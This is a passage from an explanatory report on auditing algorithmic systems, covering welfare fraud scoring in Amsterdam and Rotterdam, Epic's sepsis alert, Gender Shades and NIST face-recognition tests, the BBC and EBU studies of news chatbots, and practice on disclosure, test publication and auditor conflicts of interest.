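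Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that the decision returned applicants to a process with biases of its own. That criticism is fair, because the pilot gives no clear evidence that caseworkers were fairer. But in March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection would apply even if the model had identical error rates for every group.

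### A contrasting case in Rotterdam

Amsterdam tested its model before relying on it, but Rotterdam used its model for several years to score people already on welfare. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

The reporters also had different access. They used freedom-of-information law to obtain Rotterdam's code, training data and model, according to the web project *rotterdam risk score*. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) explain that this let the team test the model on anonymised data about real residents. The reporters could therefore run tests without relying on city staff.

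They found bias against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the inputs included recipients' clothing and their fluency in Dutch. Such inputs are open to objection whatever the outcomes, because a caseworker's opinion of someone's clothes is hard to verify or challenge. Changing a person's details and comparing the scores can show only which details affect the score. Measuring how often the model wrongly flags people in each group also requires reliable outcome data, which Amsterdam's trial at least tried to collect.

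### Testing a hospital alert on real patients

Hospitals have better outcome records than welfare offices, but they still have to decide what counts as the outcome. For example, doctors have several definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is less likely to kill if treated early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals' patient-record software, released a model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis.

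A University of Michigan team published the best-known outside test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool in 2021, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The tool raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those alerts were right. It missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

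The two sets of figures differed partly because Epic and the Michigan team labelled sepsis cases differently. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it, so an alert could count as correct when it only repeated what they already suspected. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had acted.

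#### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025. The four health systems in the study also ran the old version silently on the same patients, which makes this a much better comparison than setting the new results beside those from 2021:

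| Measure, range across the four systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second row uses a threshold that catches 60% of cases at each site. The new version did better at every site, and its AUROC was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But staff would still have received about three to seven false alarms for every correct one. The threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

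The 60% figure also leaves out some of the sickest patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. This removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

The results also depend on whether the auditor counts patients or scores, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of scores above the threshold. Counting by patient better shows how many people the tool identifies, while counting by score shows how often a warning is urgent. By August 2025, 95 health organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the old one.

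#### One model, three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the second version against three definitions at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They used the same 198,494 visits from March to August 2024 each time:

| Definition and usual purpose | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (research) | 5,832 | 0.89 |
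| SEP-1 (hospital quality reports) | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event (public-health monitoring) | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could choose SEP-1 to get a flattering figure. But at every threshold, a larger share of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as having sepsis. The hospitals had also used Sepsis-3 to train the model.

The choice of patients had an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was only 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered a lactic acid test, a common sign that staff already suspect sepsis.

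The Mass General Brigham team hid the scores from staff, so the model could not influence the outcomes used to test it. In the four-system study, staff received the new version's alerts. If an alert had led a doctor to treat an infection early enough to prevent sepsis, it would have appeared in the records as a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, so such cases probably did not distort the results much, but there is also no sign in the study that the alerts prevented sepsis.

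## What auditors report, and how companies reply

Epic's sepsis model scored 0.94 or 0.85 on the same hospital visits, depending on how the researchers defined sepsis. Readers need to know the definition to interpret either score, so auditors have to publish enough of their method to show what the headline figure measures, and ideally enough for another team to repeat the test.

### What a reader needs to know

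The advice in AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which comes from an international group of government AI testing bodies, is to state the purpose of the test, the method, the version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds what the auditors left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them. For a tool already in use, a complete report would cover:

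- the product, the model version if the auditors know it, and the date of every test
- the accounts and settings, including the registered age, memory and search, and whether requests went through the interface or the API
- the test inputs, how the auditors chose them and what kind of use they represent
- how many times the auditors sent each input, and any runs they discarded
- the grading rules, who or what did the grading, and how often graders agreed
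- the results for each group and type of input, with margins of error
- who paid for the audit, and any other ties to the company or its rivals
- what access the company gave or refused, and whether it could remove findings or delay publication
- the company's reply, and the auditors' answer to it

Margins of error are easy to leave out and can change the conclusion. In the AAIMES Network's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

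Common Sense Media's 2026 audit of ChatGPT for Teens covers much of this list, including OpenAI's objection to a draft and the auditors' answer. But it leaves out how often the graders agreed and whether the underlying model changed between the two rounds of testing. Only OpenAI could have told the auditors whether the model changed.

The GAO did not disclose which of the four chatbots produced which plan in its covert test of attack planning. Withholding this may keep attackers from going straight to the product that is easiest to misuse, but it also prevents customers from avoiding that product and spares the companies a direct comparison with their rivals.

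### From private notice to publication

Over about 30 years, computer-security researchers have worked out a usual procedure for telling a company about a flaw, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines it as reporting the flaw privately to the software's maker and allowing enough time for a repair before telling the public.

The Gender Shades audit of bias in face-analysis software followed a similar procedure. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) sets out that procedure as a model for other auditors. In May 2017, the auditors documented flaws in products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. On 19 December, they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed and gave them time to respond. The findings became public, with the companies named, on 9 February 2018. When the lead author presented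 the paper at a conference on 24 February, she included IBM's updated results.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, just before the conference. Microsoft and Megvii took 189 and 190 days, so their new versions came more than four months after publication. If the auditors had waited for every company, they would have published nothing until late June. The wait might have been even longer, because the two slower companies would have been under less pressure without the publicity.

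How long auditors should wait before publishing depends largely on who could use the details. A trick that makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon is useful to attackers, and the people at risk can do little to protect themselves, so the case for letting the company fix the flaw first is strong. Details of bias in hiring software are much less useful to attackers, and an employer who learns about the bias can stop using the tool. Suppose such a tool wrongly rejects 40 qualified women a day. If publication would persuade employers to switch it off, each month of delay means about 1,200 more wrongful rejections.

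Auditors can sometimes avoid the choice by publishing the finding early and the instructions for reproducing it later. They should set the publication date when they send the private notice, so that a company can't delay the report by not answering.

#### The right of reply

The company can also use the waiting period to correct the auditors' mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company point out factual errors in a draft, supply evidence the auditors missed and respond to their preliminary conclusions. The auditors would record the company's objections and how they dealt with them, so that readers can judge both. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator could settle the dispute without holding up the rest of the audit. The company would not get to approve the conclusions. A right of reply should not include the power to remove findings, though some embedded evaluators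 have let companies have that power.

A company's reply deserves as much scrutiny as the audit. IBM responded to Gender Shades with its own version of the test, in which its new software misidentified the gender of 3.46% of darker-skinned women. The auditors' follow-up found an error rate of about 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors had counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but IBM's applies only to customers who use the same cutoff.

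### Flaws that affect several companies

Gender Shades had only three companies to notify, but a flaw in a widely used AI model can affect its developer, every business that has built a product on it, and sometimes competitors' products. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the Google DeepMind researcher Nicholas Carlini said that professional security testers have rules about whom to tell and when, but that when he found AI flaws, he wrote a paper and posted it online.

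In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to implement much of Longpre's 2025 proposal for shared flaw reporting. They first consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting channels, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. The reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Only two included a question about whether the sender had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who receive reports called this critical for deciding what to deal with first. The researchers also found little sign that AI developers passed reports on to competitors.

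FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory. The software then produces one report in a format that other organisations' computers can process, suggests recipients based on the affected product, and sends the report to those the user selects without keeping a copy. Users with evidence of child abuse material get directions to the proper authorities instead, because possessing such evidence can be a crime.

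Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the software leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sharing a report more widely also raises the risk of a leak, and if one company announces its repair early, attackers can try the same trick on the others. Someone who notifies ten companies should therefore give them all the same publication date, late enough for most of them to finish their repairs.

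### Whether to publish the test questions

CCDH published the 60 requests from its August 2025 test of ChatGPT, so critics can judge whether they were reasonable and send them again. But OpenAI could also have trained its model to refuse those 60 requests without making it safer on others. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, which may include published tests. On some subjects, a list of requests that succeeded would also help anyone who wanted to do harm.

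Auditors have three main options:

| Option | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every question | The choice of questions, the grading and the result | The company can fix only those questions, and some may help people do harm |
| Publish a random part | The grading and wording of that part | Outsiders have to trust the auditors about the rest |
| Publish none | Only the auditors' description of the test | Nobody else can spot a badly worded question or a grading mistake |

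Publishing a random part of a chatbot test is often the best choice, because the auditor can use the unpublished requests to check whether a fix works beyond the published ones. Suppose an auditor has 800 requests and publishes 400, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of each half. A year later, the rate is 5% on the published half and 15% on the other. If the auditor had published all 800, it might have reported a fall of 15 percentage points, although the chatbot had improved by only about 5 points on requests the company had not seen.

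How many test questions to hold back is still in dispute. The AAIMES Network thinks the share would have to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. A good score on the held-back questions might then show only that the developer had trained the tool on that style of question.

Even if auditors keep a question from the public, the company can see it once they send it through the company's own product. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditors' consent. It also suggests adding "canary" data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model has learned from the test. Auditors who work without the company's cooperation are unlikely to get the promise not to use test material, so they need to write new questions for each re-audit.

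For the most dangerous material, the AAIMES Network recommends giving different readers different amounts of detail. The developer may need the exact request that got past its safeguards, and a government testing body might receive it under strict controls. Everyone else would get an account of how the auditors wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless examples.

Publishing an audit in full has fewer drawbacks when it covers written policies than when it tests a chatbot. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers published all 780 individual scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. A chatbot that learns to refuse one published request may still answer a similar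 one, but a company that rewrites its policy to satisfy a published criterion has made the commitment the researchers wanted, even if it has not yet kept it.

### How much companies and outsiders disclose

AI companies often describe outside tests too briefly for readers to judge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reviewed practice up to December 2025, including system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models. Some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, often without describing their methods, and some did not name the evaluators.

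*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them produced entirely by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the test. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

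Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside studies of the seven subjects, so nearly every study they found would have had something to report, but they counted a developer's release report even if it ignored a subject completely. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, so a bad test described thoroughly could score 3.

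Sampling does not explain the changes within individual companies as easily. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its early Llama models, but only vague mentions with the most recent release in the study. Across developers, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a commercial developer, said evaluations often went ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

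Outside auditors can't fill all of these gaps, because testing a chatbot for bias doesn't reveal facts such as what the company paid its data labellers. Only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders had published almost nothing on the subject.

### Report templates and public registers

A standard template would make omissions easier to notice, because an empty box for the model version is easier to spot than a missing sentence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published a template for evaluation reports. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the test, and any limits on access or publication. The AAIMES Network supports templates but warns that a rigid one could encourage gaming. Chatbot tests and audits of welfare records need different details,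 so a short common section with separate pages for each kind of audit would probably work better than one long form.

Templates don't help when an audit is never made public. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other industries and list only four as requiring the auditor or company to publish the contents in some form. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an oversight body run a public tracker for AI. For each company, it would show the safety policies, the regulations that apply, the lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

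Such a register would be more useful if auditors had to enter each audit before they knew the result. If a company commissioned five audits of a hiring tool and published only the two it liked, readers could then see that three were missing, which a register of published reports wouldn't reveal. Each entry could also include the main questions and what would count as failure, making either harder to change later.

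Raji and colleagues also propose a national system through which people could report harm from AI tools, so that auditors could see where to look. They caution that some groups complain less than others. People in poorer neighbourhoods of US cities, for example, report fewer problems with their streets to city hotlines. A tool may draw few complaints because it is harmless, or because the people it harms don't know that they can complain, or even that a company used AI.

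### Conflicts of interest

Research on other industries gives good reason to worry about auditors who are chosen and paid by the company they audit. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors gave more accurate reports when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the firms they inspected. Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Financial auditors also tend to do worse audits when they hope to sell the client other services.

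The hiring-software company Pymetrics helped its auditors decide which questions to ask, in what they called a "cooperative audit". HireVue required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results of its audit.

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help start. Auditors would then depend less on any one client. But if the industry body also chose the auditors, they would still have reason to avoid offending the industry, so an independent board should appoint them.

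If a company pays its auditor directly, the fee should not depend on the result, and the contract should guarantee the auditor's right to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that audit firms not rely on one client for much of their income, and that they keep audits separate from consulting. Requiring auditors to rotate between clients is a less certain remedy. It prevents them from becoming too close to a company, but each new auditor has to learn the company's systems.

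Campaign groups have a different incentive. CCDH wants stricter laws for online platforms, and a high failure rate helps its case. This could influence which requests it writes, how strictly it grades the answers and which results it puts in a press release. Changing who pays would not help, because the incentive comes from the group's aims. A better safeguard is to set the requests and grading rules in advance, include harmless requests, and have graders outside the campaign mark a sample of the answers. CCDH published its requests, so others can at least check which ones it chose.

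Broadcasters that audit chatbots are testing products that use their journalism and compete for their audiences. They may also want payment from the companies, or rules that favour news publishers. But their journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot has misquoted a story. Broadcasters have a stronger commercial interest in how chatbots credit sources than in whether a date is right. Reporting sourcing errors and factual errors separately lets readers discount the sourcing figures without dismissing the factual ones. Broadcasters should also disclose any lawsuits or licensing talks with the companies they test, hide product names from graders, and ask people outside the news industry to grade some of the answers.

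Some nonprofits work with the companies they audit. In January 2024 Common Sense Media announced a partnership with OpenAI to produce AI guidance for families, and in 2026 it rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk". Such a harsh rating is evidence that the partnership hasn't made its audits more lenient, but the partnership could still have subtler effects, such as on which products the organisation tests or when it publishes. A nonprofit in this position should publish the terms of the partnership and any money involved, keep the staff who manage the partnership out of the audit, and test rival products the same way.

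## How one audit leads to a larger one

Auditors who follow an earlier team may be able to save a good deal of work by reusing its questions, labelled photographs or records, marking criteria and list of error types, and by using its results as a baseline. But the earlier team made these for particular tools and particular people, so a larger audit has to change some of them. Questions about the news need translating, and some will be out of date. Criteria that a few colleagues understood without discussion need written examples once hundreds of people apply them. The baseline is useful only for products the earlier team tested, and only if the two audits' methods are similar enough that a change in score reflects a change in the product.

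A test of face-analysis software on 1,270 people was followed by a US government test on 18 million photographs. Similarly, one broadcaster's study of news chatbots grew into a study by 22 broadcasters.

### The faces of 1,270 politicians

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman (*Gender Shades*, 2018). Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (under the name Face++) each sold such software to developers, who could build it into their own products.

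The usual test sets contained very few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, they made up 4.4%, or about 22 people. The researchers therefore built a new set from official photographs of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and most members had either clearly dark or clearly light skin. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers divided the scale into a lighter group and a darker group of three types each.

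These were the error rates, in percentages:

| Group (share of the test set) | Microsoft | Megvii | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (21.3%) | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men (25.0%) | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women (23.3%) | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men (30.3%) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

The bottom row depends on who is in the test set. Microsoft's 6.3% is the average of its four group rates, weighted by the size of each group:

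0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3

Weighted by IJB-A's mix of people, the same four error rates would have averaged 2.2%, because 59% of the people in that set were lighter-skinned men. A company could have reported almost 98% accuracy for software that misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and the members' skin types varied. There, Microsoft's software made mistakes only with darker-skinned women, whom it misclassified 23.8% of the time. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

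Gender Shades itself borrowed its way of measuring errors from an earlier test of gender-guessing software by NIST, the US standards institute, which had found that the software did worse on women. NIST had used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same measure on a different set of people. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the audit was not fully independent of one of the companies it tested.

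### Did naming the companies make the difference?

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' new versions. They added Amazon, whose face recognition US police were using, and Kairos, a small company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women, in percentages:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in points |
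|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | −19.3 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 | −30.4 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | −17.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | unknown |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | unknown |

Chance can't explain the improvement, since Microsoft's errors on the set's roughly 271 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to 4. The re-audit left out photographs in which the software found no face, which could make a product that often fails to detect dark-skinned people look more accurate than it is. But that alone is unlikely to account for such a large drop in errors in all three products.

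It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to the audit. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions, which is good evidence that it influenced them. But companies update their software anyway, and some of the gain might have come without any publicity. To separate the two, an auditor would subtract the change at companies that the first audit did not name from the change at those it did:

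effect of naming = change at named companies − change at unnamed companies

We don't know how much Amazon's and Kairos's error rates changed, because nobody tested them on these photographs in 2017. If Amazon's rate was 50% that year, it fell by almost 19 points without the company being named, about as much as Microsoft's. If it was 31%, it didn't fall at all. The two companies' 2018 rates are similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is consistent with only the named companies having improved, but also with Amazon and Kairos having improved a lot from a worse start.

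Kairos would have been a poor comparison even with a 2017 figure, because its chief executive had written about Gender Shades and the company therefore had the same reason to look for the problem as the rivals named in the audit. The evidence supports the narrower claims that the audit helped prompt two companies to fix a fault and that the fault could be greatly reduced within months.

### From gender guesses to face recognition

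In December 2019, NIST published a much larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It covered 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, visa, immigration and border records.

NIST tested face recognition, which compares two photographs and can produce false matches or miss true ones. Gender-guessing software looks at one photograph and chooses between two labels, so software can be good at one task and bad at the other.

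The Gender Shades photographs would have been of little use for testing face-matching algorithms. There was only one picture of each person, so nobody could test for missed matches. The photographs would also have produced too few false matches to compare groups. The 271 darker-skinned women make 36,585 possible pairs. In NIST's current tables for false matches, each algorithm is set to match about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall. At that rate, the women's photographs would yield about one false match, and at ten times that rate, only 11.

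With millions of photographs, Grother and colleagues could measure such differences. Rates of false matches often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually varied by less than a factor of 3. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, had low rates of false matches for East Asians. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among children and elderly people than the middle-aged. In searches of a whole database, though, some highly accurate algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

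Grother and colleagues list the re-audit and an earlier version of Gender Shades among the studies that motivated their work, along with a Georgetown University report on police use of face recognition and several studies of face recognition itself. They note that the two audits "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people had widely cited them as evidence against face recognition, and that NIST wanted to measure similar effects in recognition. NIST took up the audits' question but used its own photographs and measures. It replaced skin type with race for the police photographs and with country of birth for the rest.

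The larger test also had a drawback, because developers chose which algorithms to send to NIST, and these were prototypes that might differ from their products. Gender Shades had examined software that anyone could buy. Grother and colleagues therefore advised owners of face-recognition systems to test their own algorithm on their own images.

#### Where NIST's testing stands

NIST has since split the programme into one part for recognising people and another for analysing faces, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Grother and colleagues had complained that this distinction was missing from reports about bias.

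NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now compares false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, it gives the highest group rate divided by the lowest. This ratio can be unstable, as it was in the UK police tests, but it also compares the highest rate with the average. The latest demographic results are dated 5 March 2025.

The wider programme has continued since then. NIST put its face tests on hold in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. It had new results for one-to-one matching by 23 January 2026 and for database searches by August 2026, when the vendor Idemia advertised its first-place rankings in SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026). A vendor's overall rank doesn't show whether its error rates are similar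 across groups, so a buyer would need to look up both.

### From one broadcaster to 22

In February 2025 the BBC published a study of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. BBC journalists found a significant issue in 51% of the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger version of the study with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported the results in October.

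The second study used the same four chatbots and most of the same method. Journalists again marked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization" (adding a point of view the source did not express). An issue was significant if it had a material effect, for example if a wrong fact could seriously mislead a reader.

To include more countries, the organisers had every broadcaster ask the same 30 core questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and let them add custom questions about local news. Eighteen broadcasters translated the core questions first. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block chatbots from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the chatbots had access to material that they might lack in ordinary use.

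One Finnish broadcaster took part in two languages, which made 23 sets of answers. With 30 questions and four chatbots, that gave a possible 2,760 answers. The journalists marked 2,709 of them, all produced between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and found a significant issue in 45%. These are the rates for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
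| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%. Adding languages and countries changed Gemini's results the most. In the BBC's part of the second study, about half of Gemini's answers had a significant issue, compared with 76% across all the broadcasters. For the other three products, the share was about a third in both cases. A study limited to the BBC would have shown that Gemini was the weakest of the four, but greatly underestimated how weak it was elsewhere.

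All of these figures describe the products as they were in mid-2025. By October that year, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

### Why 51% to 45% is not the trend

The 51% comes from one broadcaster's answers and the 45% from 22 broadcasters' answers, so the difference does not show that chatbots improved by six percentage points. As with Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether results for the other 21 broadcasters had improved, because they have no earlier figure.

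The BBC's answers alone give a closer comparison. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in the second study. If every answer were independent, the margin of error on this 14-point fall would be about 8 points. The true margin is wider, because each question went to all four chatbots and a hard question is likely to cause issues in several of their answers.

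The fall was also uneven. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. Copilot's sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%, but Gemini's stayed at about 47%.

Even the BBC comparison involves several changes besides the passage of time:

| What changed | Likely effect on the second result |
|---|---|
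| The organisers chose the core questions further ahead, so fewer were about fast-moving stories | Makes the chatbots look better |
| The BBC had tested ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro, but the second study used free versions | Probably makes them look worse |
| Refusals fell from 13 to 1 | May make them look worse, if they now answer questions they would once have avoided |
| Some definitions changed slightly | Unclear |

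The choice of questions alone could have a large effect on an audit's results. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Suppose an auditor with 30 questions replaced 10 that chatbots usually fail 45% of the time with 10 that they fail 15% of the time. The overall failure rate would drop by 10 points even if the chatbots stayed the same.

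The BBC figures therefore suggest a real improvement in some respects, particularly in Gemini's accuracy, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of its size. A third round could give a better estimate by keeping the product tier the same and choosing the questions by a fixed rule, such as using the most common news searches of the previous week. The organisers could also ask both the free and paid versions some of the questions, to measure how much of the earlier change came from switching between them.

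### Testing more with fewer people

The EBU study grew by dividing the work between a central team and the participating broadcasters. The central team wrote the core questions, the definitions and the training material, with examples of how minor and significant issues differ. Each broadcaster supplied its own journalists, and a total of 271 journalists marked 3,062 answers, including those to custom questions. The EBU acknowledges that this method is too labour-intensive for regular large-scale testing.

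Auditors can use software to collect answers instead of doing it by hand. Wang and colleagues, who compared chatbots' interfaces with their APIs, released the program they used to send questions through the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites. Another team can run it on later versions of the chatbots without writing its own, which also removes one possible reason for a different result. But the program may stop working if a company redesigns its website.

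Speed remains a constraint. At Wang and colleagues' pace, five full runs of their six general tests would have taken 119 days, compared with less than four days for the shortened set, a published selection of the most informative questions. But the questions that best distinguished older models may not be the best ones for newer models.

#### AI agents with accounts of their own

A fixed list of questions can't show how a product treats someone over several weeks. To study that, an auditor needs simulated users that react to what they see, and a new method uses AI models as those users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on the social network X for *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. The data come from 5 to 28 November 2024, around the US presidential election, so the results describe X as it was then.

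The researchers wrote 14 personas from census and polling data, each with an age, sex, home city, education and political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts. For each post that X showed an account, GPT-4o received the post and the persona, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted anything. Each was scheduled to browse for about ten minutes eight times a day, for a total of about 36,000 hours, far more than a team of human testers could manage.

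Half of the sessions used the feed that X's algorithm selects, and half used the feed that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithm's feed, a relative increase of 39%. For left-leaning personas, the algorithm's feed had 80% more toxic posts than the chronological feed, while for right-leaning personas there was no significant change.

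The design also extends the paired test to an account's whole history. Within each persona, 20 accounts had a profile that matched the persona. The other 60 displayed a different age, sex or location, while GPT-4o kept the same instructions. Any consistent difference in what X showed them should therefore come from the profile. When averaged over all 14 personas, no effect remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, but the effects went in different directions. Morosini and colleagues treat this part as exploratory because each comparison had only 20 accounts per side.

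The study was less varied than it looks, because its 1,120 accounts were copies of only 14 personas, much as CCDH's 1,200 ChatGPT answers came from only 60 requests. All the accounts were new, and an instruction pushed GPT-4o to react to at least one post in five, which real users may not do. If GPT-4o misjudges what a conservative pensioner would like, all 80 copies of that persona will make the same mistake. This distorts the comparison between profiles less, because the mistake affects both sides equally.

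Auditors could use the same approach to test a chatbot with long-term memory. Agents that differ only in the age or name on their accounts would talk with the chatbot for weeks. Auditors would still have to check the agents against some real users and grade conversations that would vary somewhat from agent to agent.

### What a larger audit can miss

Some of the most serious errors in the EBU study would be easy to overlook without local knowledge. Perplexity told a Czech broadcaster that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when it neither prohibits nor permits it. Asked in French whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as reporting by Radio France. A grader who did not recognise the programme could have accepted it as a respectable source.

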